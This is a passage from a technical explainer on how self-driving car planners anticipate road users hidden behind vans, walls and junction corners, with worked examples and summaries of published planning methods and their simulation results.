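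At a blind junction, a car that drives right at the safety limit brakes late and hard, as the car with the filter did at the crest. Naumann's planner compares several candidate drives, some slower than others. For each one, it calculates how hard the car would have to brake if a vehicle came into view at each replanning step, and how likely that is. The maximum probability it allows is lower for harder braking. It chooses the fastest drive that stays within these probability limits.

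The software uses the traffic on the cross street to calculate the probability that the car will have to react. It takes the gaps between passing vehicles and subtracts the safety margins and the time the car needs to cross. If the remaining time is 80% of the total, the car will have to react on 20% of its approaches.

The software then spreads this 20% over the approach, according to how much of the relevant stretch of road comes into view at each moment. That stretch leaves out vehicles so close to the junction that they will be gone before the car arrives, and vehicles so far away that they will arrive after the car has left.

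Suppose the car has to react to a vehicle on 20% of approaches, and it can observe 25% of the relevant stretch at one replanning moment and 75% at the next. The chance that a vehicle comes into view in between and forces a reaction is 50% of 20%, or 10%. If the car would then have to brake at 3 m/s², and the planner allows at most a 5% chance of braking that hard, it rejects this plan and tries one that slows earlier. On a quieter street, where the car has to react on only 4% of approaches, the chance is 2% and the planner accepts the faster plan, although the worst case is the same.

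A wrong traffic estimate therefore makes the ride less comfortable but not less safe. If the street is busier than the software assumes, the car brakes hard more often than intended, but it can still stop. The 2019 study demonstrated the method in one scenario, adapted from the CommonROAD collection of test situations for planners. The thesis applies the method to vehicles in mapped lanes, so it doesn't help with a pedestrian between parked cars.

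### A game against a hidden driver

At the crest, braking is the only useful response, but at a junction it may be better to accelerate, depending on where the other car appears. Zhang and Fisac model this as a pursuit game in which a single hidden road user, the pursuer, tries to hit the self-driving car, the evader. The pursuer always knows where the evader is, but the evader doesn't know where the pursuer is until it comes into view. Real drivers don't try to hit other cars, but the pursuer represents the worst that a hidden road user could do within set limits on speed and acceleration.

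The solution works backwards from the moment the pursuer comes into view, after which both sides can react to each other. For each state of the evader, the pursuer can force a collision from certain positions and speeds, which Zhang and Fisac call the danger zone. The pursuer can win only by entering the danger zone before coming into view.

A plan is therefore safe if, at every moment, the danger zone contains no state that a road user could have reached unseen. Zhang and Fisac prove that the car can be sure of avoiding the pursuer only if such a plan exists. Under the assumptions of the game, a less cautious planner would lose the guarantee.

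A car driving at 8 m/s, 3 m from a 4 m wide cross street, can no longer stop before the street, even braking at 8 m/s². If it accelerates at 4 m/s², it clears the street in 1.2 s, and in that time another car at 15 m/s covers about 17 m. The danger zone therefore extends about 17 m along the street, and the plan is safe if that stretch is visible and empty by the time the car is 3 m away. A planner that decided 2 s earlier, without counting on new observations, would have to allow for cars up to 47 m away.

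Zhang and Fisac tested their planner in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In one scenario, the car approached a T-junction 60 m ahead, where parked trucks hid part of the oncoming traffic. In the first run, the hidden car came into view when the self-driving car was 8 m from the junction. The other car was outside the danger zone, so the self-driving car accelerated and went first, although it could have stopped. In the second run, the hidden car came into view when the self-driving car was 15 m from the junction. Accelerating would have put the other car in the danger zone, so the self-driving car stopped, let it pass and then drove on. A comparison planner that avoided the whole reachable set always stopped before the junction and stayed there.

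In another scenario, the car was 10 m behind a truck doing 12 m/s on a two-way road. It first dropped back, because a longer gap gives a better view past the truck. It then moved into the oncoming lane and held a steady speed while it checked the road ahead of the truck, staying where it could still drop back. When it had room to merge, it accelerated and finished overtaking. In a second run, an oncoming car appeared earlier, and the self-driving car returned to its lane behind the truck. With the comparison planner, the car never left its lane.

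The guarantee depends on some simplifications. The planner plays this game against one hidden road user at a time and avoids the whole reachable set of any others. Computing the exact danger zone would take too long, so the planner tests a short list of evasive manoeuvres, which can make the zone larger than necessary but not smaller. The simulator gave the software the true position of every visible road user. A wrong prediction of the future view is less serious because the car checks its next step against current sensor data before taking it.

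Tan and colleagues use a similar contest to find test cases. For each scene, their software searches for the hidden vehicle path that leaves the self-driving car worst off even when the car responds as well as it can. Researchers have physically tested less cautious planning mainly on small robots. In *Occlusion-Aware Consistent Model Predictive Control for Robot Navigation in Occluded Obstacle-Dense Environments* (2025), a robot with car-like steering drove less cautiously among obstacles when its planner balanced progress against exploration.

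None of this helps much with a pedestrian beside a parked van, because the car has almost no time to use a new observation. More distance between the car and the van would help.

### Moving to see more

A car that changes its position can shrink the occlusion itself. Suppose traffic on a one-lane cross street comes from the right and the corner of a wall blocks the view. If the corner is a distance m to the right of the sensor's path and a distance q short of the middle of the lane, and the sensor is a distance D from the middle of the lane, the car can observe the lane up to

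view = m·D / (D − q)

In the table, m is 4 m and q is 5 m. The lane is 3.5 m wide, and the sensor is on the roof, 2 m behind the front bumper.

| Sensor to middle of lane | Bumper to edge of lane | View from usual position | View from 0.5 m further left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 11.3 m | 6.0 m | 6.8 m |
| 10 m | 6.3 m | 8.0 m | 9.0 m |
| 7 m | 3.3 m | 14.0 m | 15.8 m |
| 6 m | 2.3 m | 24.0 m | 27.0 m |
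| 5.5 m | 1.8 m | 44.0 m | 49.5 m |

Moving half a metre to the left extends the car's view by an eighth throughout the approach and takes almost no time. Edging forward over the last 1.5 m triples the view, but this works only at low speed and near the junction.

In *Negotiating Visibility for Safe Autonomous Navigation in Occluding and Uncertain Environments*, Higgins and Bezzo (2021) derived a simple rule from the geometry of a corner. Their robot tries to keep the value arctan(y/x)/y low, where y is the remaining distance to the corner and x is the sideways distance from it. Far from the corner the value is close to zero, so the robot drives normally. At the corner it approaches 1/x, and the robot can lower it only by moving sideways away from the corner. The value closely tracked the size of the hidden area, but the setting was a robot in corridors, not a car in traffic.

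Wang, Fernandez Lopez and Stiller (2020), in *Generating Efficient Behaviour with Predictive Visibility Risk for Scenarios with Occlusions*, used a measure of risk that can fall when the car moves sideways to get a better view. Their software scatters 50,000 imaginary vehicles with random positions and speeds over the lanes that have priority, and ignores those in the area the car can see. It counts how many of the rest would hit the car if the car kept its speed, and gives more weight to collisions at a higher relative speed.

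The planner predicts this risk about a second ahead for each combination of path and acceleration, and weighs it against comfort, speed and distance from the middle of the lane. It first discards every option that enters a reachable set, so the estimated risk affects only the choice among safe options.

In a simulated junction in Karlsruhe, a parked car hid the street on the right. The self-driving car moved left and started braking earlier than one using the worst-case planner of Orzechowski and colleagues. It braked more gently and had a higher average speed, with the same guarantee. In an overtaking scenario, it first moved towards the centre line to see past a slow vehicle. Without the estimated risk, the self-driving car had no reason to leave the middle of its lane. It never overtook, because the reachable set of possible oncoming traffic always covered the other lane.

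In *Occlusion-aware speed and road position planning for autonomous vehicles*, Narksri (2022) used detailed 3D maps to predict how much of the relevant road the car could see from each position in its lane. In simulations of a T-junction, a turn and the approach to a parked vehicle, a car that adjusted its position usually discovered hidden vehicles earlier than one that did not.

Moving sideways lets the car see more of the space beyond a parked van, and the gain is larger further past the van. Suppose the sensor is 20 m behind the van's front bumper and 2 m to the left of its side. One metre beyond the bumper, the car can see only 10 cm into the space in front of the van. Moving half a metre left extends that to 12.5 cm, which is too little to help. *Estimating Visibility from Alternate Perspectives* (2024) gives the example of a pedestrian crossing where a car can see the entry earlier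 from the left of its lane.

Widening the gap between the car and the van from 1 m to 1.5 m nearly doubles the speed limit the car must keep in case a pedestrian is hidden behind the van. The extra half metre helps mainly by giving the car more room to react.

### What the shift costs other road users

City lanes leave little space for such moves. A car 2 m wide in a 3.3 m lane has 65 cm on each side, so moving half a metre to the left takes it almost to the line. Two such cars normally pass with 1.3 m between them. That gap shrinks to 80 cm if one of them has shifted, and to 30 cm if both have. The shift is therefore reasonable only while the car can see that the oncoming lane is clear, or if it can move back in time.

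Moving left also opens a gap on the car's right, and a cyclist coming from behind may ride into it just before the car moves back. If the car instead moves right to see past something on its left, it closes the gap that cyclists use. Wang, Fernandez Lopez and Stiller assumed that every hidden road user was a vehicle 5 m long, so their results don't show whether the shift is safe for cyclists.

The shift may also reveal one area and hide another, so the planner first has to work out which occlusions matter most (Gilhuly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022, *Looking for Trouble*). On a narrow street with parked vans 1 m away on each side, moving half a metre left reduces the left gap to 0.5 m. The speed limit for a possible walker on that side then falls from 10 to 1 mph, so the car does best in the middle.

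### When the view never opens

Some corners are so tight that neither waiting nor moving sideways is enough. Suppose the wall in the earlier example is only 3 m from the middle of the lane. When the self-driving car's bumper is 25 cm short of the lane, its roof sensor has a view of only 16 m, which another car at 13 m/s covers in 1.2 s. The self-driving car needs about 3 s to get clear from a standstill, so it needs a view of about 38 m. It would have to move 65 cm further to get that view, which would put its nose 40 cm into the lane. Set-based planners don't count stopping there as safe, so the car waits forever.

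Narksri calls this deadlock. Naumann notes that such junctions need an extra safety condition that lets a car advance carefully, but his method doesn't include one.

Other drivers can often see the car's nose before the car's sensors can detect them, and Narksri's planner makes use of this. At the tight corner, the bumper is already past the wall and visible from the whole street while the roof sensor is still behind the wall. The planner estimates where the car can be seen from and predicts that approaching drivers may change their behaviour once they can see it. To model this behaviour, Narksri recorded 18 people making 232 crossings of blind junctions in a residential area. In an experiment at a blind junction of two narrow roads, his planner crossed, while a worst-case planner stopped and never moved again.

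The guarantee now covers only what hidden drivers do when they notice a car coming out, instead of everything they could do. A driver at 13 m/s who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 34 m to stop, and one who isn't looking doesn't stop at all. A sensor in the front bumper would solve the problem at this corner without relying on other drivers, because it would have a view of the whole street before the car entered the lane.

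Edging out is worse for a cyclist riding half a metre from the edge of the lane. When the car is about to edge out, its roof sensor can see only 11 m of her path, and a bumper 40 cm into the lane blocks her way. Narksri's data come from car drivers, so they give no basis for predicting whether she would brake or swerve.

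## How does a planner weigh the chance that someone is there?

A planner that must be safe against every possible runner has to pass a parked van at walking pace or below, on an empty industrial road as much as outside a school. To go faster, it has to accept some risk, and it needs a way to decide how much. The usual way is to compare costs. For each speed the car could choose, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm at the resulting impact speed, then adds the cost of delay and discomfort. It picks the speed with the lowest total:

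expected cost = probability of collision × harm at the impact speed + delay + discomfort

All the terms must be in the same unit, and seconds of delay will do.

### The best speed past one van

The numbers in this example are invented. A car approaches a parked van at 11 m/s (25 mph). If someone is hidden beyond the van, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they step straight into the car's path when it is 5 m away. Otherwise they cause no conflict. As in the earlier examples, the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay, so it can stop in time if it is travelling at 6 m/s.

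A collision at an impact speed of w metres per second counts as 100,000·w³ seconds of delay. At 10 m/s that is 100 million seconds, or about three years. Slowing down also adds delay, as the car brakes at a gentle 2 m/s², holds the lower speed for 20 m and accelerates back at the same rate. Each 1 m/s of slowing adds discomfort equivalent to another 0.1 s. The last four columns give the expected total penalty in seconds for four probabilities that someone is behind the van.

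| Speed past the van | Impact speed | Delay and discomfort | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m/s (25 mph) | 10.0 m/s | 0 s | 0.10 | 1.01 | 10.1 | 101 |
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 8.7 m/s | 0.33 s | 0.39 | 0.99 | 6.95 | 66.6 |
| 9 m/s (20 mph) | 7.3 m/s | 0.79 s | 0.82 | 1.18 | 4.69 | 39.8 |
| 8 m/s (18 mph) | 5.7 m/s | 1.39 s | 1.41 | 1.58 | 3.27 | 20.2 |
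| 7 m/s (16 mph) | 3.8 m/s | 2.17 s | 2.17 | 2.22 | 2.70 | 7.5 |
| 6 m/s (13 mph) | Stops in time | 3.15 s | 3.15 | 3.15 | 3.15 | 3.15 |

As the probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the best speed falls from 25 to 22, then 16, then 13 mph. Nearly all of the slowing happens between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500. Below that range the van has almost no effect on the best speed, and above it the speed falls no further because the car is already slow enough to stop. A worst-case planner would choose 13 mph in every column.

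The car that drives past at 25 mph still risks a collision. If there is a person behind 1 van in 100,000, it hits someone once in a billion passes, so a fleet that passed 100 million vans a year would hit someone about every ten years. The passengers save time, but the person hit is injured, so how many seconds of delay to accept to prevent an injury is partly a moral and political question. The planner multiplies the harm by the probability, so setting the harm ten times too low has the same effect on the chosen speed as setting the probability ten times too low.

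### Planning with a belief

In the example, the car picks one constant speed, but a real car learns more about the space beyond the van as it approaches. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) includes that learning in the calculation. Its state is everything that matters about the situation, including whether a pedestrian is behind the van. The car chooses an action, such as braking at 1.5 m/s², and the state changes with some randomness. The car then receives an observation, which may or may not include the pedestrian. Each step is scored by a reward, with penalties for crashing, driving slowly and braking hard.

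Since the planner cannot know the state, it works with its belief. A solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every belief. The best policy has the highest expected total of rewards:

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here R₀ is the reward at the present step, R₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. A policy chooses actions based on beliefs, so it is a form of contingency planning in which each branch has a probability. For example, it can have the car approach at a moderate speed, then brake if someone appears or speed up if the space turns out to be empty.

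To handle occlusions, the method must represent an unknown number of hidden cars in its state. *A POMDP maneuver planner for occlusions in urban scenarios* (Hubmann, Quetschlich and colleagues, 2019) uses a single phantom vehicle for each hidden lane, and *Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Hubmann, 2021) explains the model in full. The phantom starts at the edge of the field of view, extends back infinitely and can drive at 130% of the speed limit, so it covers every car that could be in the lane. The state also includes a yes-or-no variable for whether any car is there.

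For each imagined step forward, the planner calculates what the car would see. If the step uncovers more of the lane, the phantom may drive out. The probability is the newly visible length divided by the average distance between cars, which Hubmann sets at 100 m, so a step that uncovers 20 m has a 20% chance of revealing a car. If none appears, the phantom moves back to the new edge of the visible area. The resulting policy has one branch in which the self-driving car crosses and another in which it stops, and it chooses between them at the point where it will be able to see far enough.

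Hubmann tested the POMDP planner in simulation at a left turn where the corner of a house hid part of another lane. He compared it with a simple planner that used only what the car could currently see and with a planner that was given the positions of all hidden cars. The other car started from one of seven positions or was absent, and each case ran 50 times. The self-driving car took 12.1 s on average with the POMDP, 14.2 s with the simple planner and 11.5 s when given the hidden cars' positions. The simple planner was about 17% slower than the POMDP by these figures, though Hubmann's text gives 30%.

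The advantage depended on where the other car was. It was 5.5 s in one case, but in another the POMDP was no faster than the simple planner and changed speed more. When a vehicle ahead blocked the view instead of a house, the planners performed similarly because that vehicle soon drove off.

In a harder left turn, a car that could only change its speed got stuck at the junction. When it could also move sideways, it got a better view and completed the turn. Searching for such a plan was too slow to do while driving, so Hubmann added a reward for seeing more of the road, to steer the solver towards such plans.

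His other rewards show how a planner's settings can contain unstated value judgments. The planner loses 20,000 points for a crash at any speed, so touching a car at walking pace counts as much as hitting it at full speed. It loses 400 points per one-second step for each 1 m/s it drives below the desired speed. In the left-turn test the speed limit was 5.5 m/s, so a crash counted about as much as nine seconds at a standstill, before discounting. Such weights may work in a simulator with a few cars, but nobody would choose them to weigh injuries against delay.

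### Pedestrians in the model

In *Improved Occlusion Scenario Coverage with a POMDP-based Behavior Planner*, Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues extended the phantoms to pedestrians. Their planner places phantom pedestrians at the edges of occlusions near crosswalks and bus stops and has them walk across the road at 1.25 m/s. The chance that one appears is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with distance from a crosswalk or bus stop. The second depends, as in Hubmann's model, on how much hidden space the next step would uncover.

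Suppose, with invented values, that location adds 20% to the estimated chance that someone is there at a crosswalk, and that this falls steadily to zero 20 m away. At 5 m, location adds 15%. If the next step uncovers 5 m of a path on which the planner expects one person every 50 m, that adds 10%, for a total of 25%. At 20 m or more from any crosswalk, the same step would give only 10%.

In simulation, the car crept forward at a crosswalk partly hidden by a parked car, stopped for two pedestrians and then drove on. At a bus stop, it avoided a passenger who walked out in front of the bus. In both scenes, a version that assumed someone would always appear stopped and did not move again. The paper describes individual scenes and does not report how often the car collides over many runs.

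Zhang and colleagues also gave a collision with a phantom a penalty of 10,000 points, against 100,000 for a collision with a real road user. They ran many simulations to find weights that worked. However, if the car hit the person a phantom stands for, that person would be real. Reducing the penalty tenfold has the same effect as dividing the probability that she appears by ten, so the planner acts as if she were a tenth as likely to appear as its stated probability.

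### Why sampled futures miss rare events

Planners cannot solve problems like these exactly. Hubmann's planner chooses among four accelerations in one-second steps over six seconds, which gives 4,096 action sequences. If each step could also bring any of ten observations, the tree would have about 4 billion branches. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, lists the usual shortcuts for driving, such as short planning horizons, few actions, and steps that vary in length. Zhang and colleagues use three accelerations and lengthen the steps from 0.5 to 2 s. With steps that long, two simulated road users could pass through each other between checks, so the software also tests whether their paths cross.

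Even after such cuts, planners like these draw possible futures at random, play them out and average the results instead of working through the whole tree. If an event has probability p and the planner draws n independent futures, the chance that none of them contains the event is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the true chance of a person behind the van is 1 in 1,000 and the solver draws 100 possible situations. About 90% of the time, none of them contains a person, and the planner chooses 25 mph as if the space were empty. In the other 10%, at least one does, so the planner acts on a probability of 1 in 100 or more and chooses 13 mph. It never chooses 16 mph, the right speed for the true chance. If the solver draws new situations in every planning cycle, the car may also brake and accelerate for no visible reason.

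More samples help, but the number needed grows quickly as events get rarer. With 10,000 samples, a 1 in 100,000 event is again missing 90% of the time. In the example, the person is dangerous only if she steps out at the wrong moment, which is 10,000 times rarer than her being there. The planner also divides its samples among the branches of the tree, so estimates for later steps may rest on only a few futures.

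A solver can draw dangerous events more often than they occur and give each one a smaller weight in the average. This keeps the expected cost correct, but only if someone has thought to include those events. Hubmann acknowledges that his solver can miss important episodes, and suggests formally verifying the chosen action before the car carries it out. Zhang and Fisac similarly argue that POMDP planners in general are less conservative than worst-case methods but don't guarantee safety.

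### Risk as one cost among several

A simpler approach leaves out the tree of future observations and estimates the risk of each candidate motion directly. In *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2018) scatter imaginary vehicles along every hidden stretch of lane, about 33,000 per 100 m, each with a random speed between 0 and 12 m/s. The software moves them all forward by 1.5 s and counts those that land in the self-driving car's lane, giving more weight to those closer to where the car would be. It weighs this total against how far the car would be from its desired speed, chooses the best acceleration and repeats the calculation every 0.1 s.

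Researchers simulated left turns to test a planner that accounts for vehicles it cannot see. They used the layouts of 73 real intersections around Ann Arbor, Michigan, added buildings 2 m from the road, and ran 2,000 turns with five other vehicles at each intersection. The median collision rate across intersections was 1.45%, compared with 5.40% for a planner that considered only visible vehicles. The 95th-percentile rate was 2.61%, compared with 12.64%. The ride was also smoother because the car slowed before other vehicles came into view.

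One collision in every 69 turns would still be intolerable on a real street, though the rate is higher than in real traffic because the simulated vehicles hold a constant speed and never brake for the self-driving car. The planner also looks only 1.5 s ahead, while a car at 10 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 2.5 s to stop. At an empty junction, the same planner kept its speed where the set-based planner of Orzechowski and colleagues slowed down. The set-based planner has to slow down there to keep its guarantee, although Yu and colleagues count keeping speed as an improvement.

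The measure is also not quite a probability, because the number of imaginary vehicles depends on the length of hidden road, and the software uses the same density on a main road as in a cul-de-sac. Yu and colleagues spread the vehicles' positions and speeds evenly because they assume no prior knowledge, but they say a planner could use better information if it had any.

A planner by Trauth, Moller and Betz generates many candidate paths and, according to Wang and colleagues, uses the likelihood of occlusions and collisions to choose a less risky one. Moller and colleagues later added a memory of earlier observations to this kind of risk assessment. In their simulations, the combined method kept traffic flowing while acting early on hidden dangers, though they say it still needs validation in the real world. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023)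 reports 500 runs of each of five simulated scenes, two of which were repeated with a real car. One of the earlier methods it used for comparison could not handle hidden pedestrians.

A planner that treats risk as a penalty can always pick a best plan, although that plan may still be dangerous. If risk is a hard constraint instead, a street with many hidden areas may leave no permitted plan, and *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* notes that the car can then be blocked completely.

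### A limit on the probability of a collision

Wang and colleagues keep a constraint but place it on the probability of a collision instead of on the collision itself. Let S be the event that the car keeps a minimum distance from every pedestrian over the next T seconds. The safety probability is

Ψ = P(S | what the car can observe now)

The designer chooses a tolerance ε, for example 0.05, and the car must keep Ψ at or above 1 − ε. The rule for doing so limits how fast Ψ may fall:

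rate of change of Ψ ≥ −α·(Ψ − (1 − ε))

α is a constant between 0 and 1, set to 0.2 in the paper's main tests. With ε = 0.1, a safety probability Ψ of 0.95 may fall by at most 0.01 per second. At 0.90 it must not fall, and at 0.85 it must rise by at least 0.01 per second.

The proof tracks the margin h = Ψ − (1 − ε). In one time step Δt, the expected margin falls by at most α·h·Δt, which is no more than h for short steps. The margin therefore stays at zero or above on average, provided it starts there and an action that satisfies the rule exists at every step.

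Ψ changes when the car moves and when it changes speed, so the rule becomes a limit on acceleration. Let Ψ_p be the change in Ψ per metre travelled and Ψ_v the change per 1 m/s of extra speed. A car at speed v with acceleration u must satisfy

Ψ_v·u + Ψ_p·v ≥ −α·(Ψ − (1 − ε))

Suppose the car drives at 8 m/s, each metre closer to the crossing lowers Ψ by 0.005, and each extra 1 m/s of speed lowers it by 0.04. If Ψ is exactly at the threshold, the rule becomes −0.04u − 0.04 ≥ 0, where u is the acceleration, so the car must brake at 1 m/s² or harder. The controller picks the permitted acceleration closest to the one the car would normally use. This takes very little computing time because the rule is linear in u.

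The published algorithm is slightly looser than the theorem, which requires the rule at every step. The algorithm applies the rule only when Ψ is at or below the threshold and otherwise lets the car drive normally.

### Estimating Ψ by simulation

No sensor can measure Ψ, so the researchers estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation, running many random trials and counting the outcomes. In each trial, a simulated car starts at a given position and speed, and pedestrians arrive at random from behind the truck. The car drives normally until a pedestrian is visible, then brakes. The share of trials without a collision in 10 s is the estimate of Ψ. The researchers repeat this on a grid of positions 2 m apart and speeds 0.5 m/s apart and store the results in a table that the car uses as it drives.

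The earlier comparison at this crossing used one starting position, but the paper also gives results for others, again with 50 trials each in the CARLA simulator. Each cell shows the share of trials without a collision and the travel time. The tolerance ε was 5% in the first case and 10% in the other two.

| Controller | Start 180 m away at 5 m/s | Start 120 m away at 3 m/s | Start 60 m away at 2 m/s |
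|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100%, 25.4 s | 100%, 21.1 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Brakes at any estimated risk | 100%, 47.0 s | 100%, 32.1 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Always stops at the crossing | 94%, 33.0 s | 96%, 27.9 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
| OA-MPC (worst-case sets) | 86%, 41.6 s | 94%, 31.4 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
| Holds a set speed | 70%, 13.2 s | 66%, 18.5 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

The new controller was much faster than the other cautious ones and at least as safe. Changing α from 0.05 to 1 made little difference, with 96% to 100% of trials safe and times between 19.8 and 23.3 s. But with 50 trials, one collision changes the share of safe trials by two percentage points, and even zero collisions are compatible with a true collision rate of almost 6%.

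The tolerances are also far too large for a street. With ε = 5%, a car that met such a crossing once a day could have a collision every three weeks and still satisfy the guarantee. A tolerance of one in a million would be closer to what people expect, but confirming it by simulation takes about three million collision-free trials for every cell of the table. Wang and colleagues say their method can use other ways of estimating risk, and they list more efficient ones as future work.

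### What the guarantee assumes about pedestrians

By the theorem, the collision probability stays within the tolerance if the estimate of Ψ is right. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the pedestrian model, in which people arrive at random times, about 6 s apart after the first, and cross at a constant 1 m/s. The test used the same model, so it does not show how the controller would perform around real pedestrians.

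In the earlier parked-van example, a car with a sideways gap of 1 m can handle a pedestrian walking at 1 m/s if it drives at 8.4 m/s (19 mph) or less. For a child running at 3 m/s, the limit is 0.4 m/s. A table of safety probabilities that covered only walkers would show no risk at 19 mph, and nothing in it would make the controller slow down for the child.

Set-based guarantees also rest on assumptions about pedestrians, but a person can read and dispute those assumptions, such as a maximum speed of 2 m/s. A probabilistic guarantee depends on the whole distribution of arrival times, speeds and reactions. If that distribution is wrong, the car may exceed the tolerance without the software detecting it.

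The controller also adjusted the car's behaviour to match different arrival patterns in tests, including one with no pedestrians. This is the advantage over worst-case planning, which would slow the car equally in all of them. It works only if the planner has the right pattern for the street.

### A model of human caution

Careful human drivers slow down past a stopped bus without calculating anything, and speed up once they can see that nobody is there. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, explain this with active inference, a theory from neuroscience. Several of the researchers work at Waymo. Their simulated driver has a belief about what is hidden and a set of preferences, and it chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy:

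expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

Pragmatic value measures how well the expected observations match the driver's preferences. This driver prefers a speed near 10 m/s, gentle acceleration and the middle of the lane, and strongly prefers to avoid a conflict with a pedestrian. Epistemic value measures how much the driver expects new observations to change the belief.

Entropy, measured in bits, is a standard measure of uncertainty. If the estimated probability that a pedestrian is there is 20%, the entropy is 0.72 bits, so a look that settles the question provides 0.72 bits of information. At 1% it provides 0.08 bits, and at exactly zero it provides none, because the planner already treats the pedestrian's absence as certain.

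In the simulations, the driver approaches a large obstruction, such as a parked bus, at the speed limit of 10 m/s. The driver believes there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian is behind it, so it slows down. After about 3 s, it can see that nobody is there and speeds up again. If the driver can also move sideways within its 3 m lane, it moves left, sees that nobody is there after about 2 s, and can speed up sooner.

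If the simulated driver believes there is a 0% chance that someone is there, it passes the bus at about 10 m/s, although the model's designers assumed a true chance of 20%. It also does not move left, because it believes there is nothing to find out. Engström and colleagues compare this false certainty to that of a drunk driver, or a novice who has not yet learned how often people step out.

The same error therefore does damage twice, because a driver who is sure that nobody is there neither slows down nor looks. An ordinary POMDP behaves the same way. It needs no separate reward for information, because information already has value whenever it leads to a better later action. But if the probability that someone is there is set to zero, no observation could change the plan. Hubmann added his reward for a better view only because his solver had trouble finding the sideways move in time.

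The simulations greatly simplify the street. There is at most one pedestrian, always at the same spot, who would always step out, and the car is a single point. In every run, nobody was actually there. The results show that one rule can produce both slowing and looking, as people do, but the bus scenario includes no comparison with human drivers' speeds. The 20% is also an input, so the model explains what a driver does with a belief but not how an experienced driver comes to have the right one.

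### From an account of drivers to a planner

*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) turns this model into a planner for self-driving cars. The planner represents its belief with 100 samples, each a possible situation with or without a pedestrian. Two additions address weaknesses of the sampling.

An extra step keeps the planner's belief that someone is there from fading while the view is blocked. For each sample that includes a pedestrian, the planner predicts where she will be next. After a few seconds, many of these predictions place her in the open, where the car detects nobody. The software would normally discard those samples, although the real pedestrian may have waited. The planner instead moves the simulated pedestrian back to her starting place as long as that place is still hidden. In the test without this step, the belief fell to zero, and the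 car accelerated and hit the pedestrian.

The other addition is hypothesis injection. For planning only, the software gives a fixed share of the samples an unusual behaviour, such as suddenly speeding up, turning back or freezing. This ensures that the imagined futures include rare behaviour, but it also overstates how often people behave that way, which makes the car more cautious than its own probability estimates would require.

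The test had five kinds of difficult pedestrian, such as one who hesitates and one who rushes out at the last moment, with 600 runs for each planner:

| Planner | Collisions | Average time in runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to visible pedestrians | 82.2% | 6.5 s |
| Slows to a fixed speed near the obstruction | 41.3% | 7.8 s |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 4.2 s |
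| Chen and colleagues | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The result depended heavily on the starting belief. The new planner collided in 75.0% of runs with a starting belief of 0, 29.3% with 0.2, 12.0% with 0.4 and 5.3% with 0.8. The time rose from 6.4 to 8.7 s. When pedestrians rushed out suddenly, the planner collided in every run with a starting belief of 0 and in none with 0.8. Raising the share of injected behaviour from zero to 80% also cut collisions from 9.5% to 2.3%.

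Every kind of pedestrian in this test enters the road, so a high starting belief is close to the truth, and the best setting may be even higher. The test has no empty streets, so it doesn't measure the time lost to needless caution. A car that started from a belief of 0.8 at every parked van would slow for hundreds of people who are not there. The experiment therefore shows that a planner can act well when its belief is good, and how badly it does when the belief is too low.

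Each planning step took about 18 ms on a graphics card, fast enough for driving. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no absolute guarantee of safety.

### Where the probabilities come from

None of these planners uses a measured probability that someone is behind a particular van. Yu and colleagues assume hidden vehicles are spread evenly, and Hubmann assumes one car per 100 m. Zhang and colleagues use a constant for each kind of place, Wang and colleagues make up arrival times, and the starting beliefs of 20% and 80% are settings. Assumed values are reasonable for testing a method, but a car in traffic needs values for the street it is on.

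A fleet could measure how often someone is hidden behind a van, because a car's sensors can check the space once the car has passed. If people are there once in 100,000 passes, a million passes would find about ten. A fleet of 1,000 cars that passed 300,000 vans a day would have a rough average for the whole city in four days. But if it split the data evenly into 1,000 combinations of place, time and weather, it would need about nine years to reach a million passes in each. Hidden people step out at the wrong moment even less often, so the chance of that is harder to measure.

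Chen and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could use context to set the starting probability that someone is there, for instance a high one when a bus has stopped at a crosswalk. But Chahe and colleagues trained similar models only on scenes with a hidden road user, so those models could not learn how often there is none. The car can then adjust the starting probability as other drivers react or keep going.

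In the van example, underestimating the probability raises the expected cost more than three times as much as overestimating it. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and the planner assumes 1 in 10,000, the car drives at 22 mph instead of 16, and the expected cost rises from 2.7 to 7.0 s. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and the planner assumes 1 in 1,000, the car drives at 16 mph instead of 22, and the expected cost rises from 1.0 to 2.2 s.

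A planner that treats both values as equally likely should use their average, about 1 in 1,800, which gives a speed of 18 mph. In ratio terms, the average is much closer to the higher value, so uncertainty about the probability is a reason to slow down.

At a junction, a hard limit can keep these errors from causing a collision, as in Naumann's planner. Beside a row of parked vans, the worst-case limit is too slow to use, so the car's speed depends on the estimated chance that someone is there.

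An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in the most dangerous places. Suppose a car passes a van outside a school at drop-off time. It uses a city-wide figure of 1 in 10,000 for the chance that someone is hidden behind the van, when the true chance is 1 in 100, so it drives past at 22 mph. If a child steps out 5 m ahead, the car hits her at about 20 mph. With the right figure, it would have been driving at 13 mph and would have stopped before reaching her.

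## Do driving systems learned from data anticipate hidden road users?

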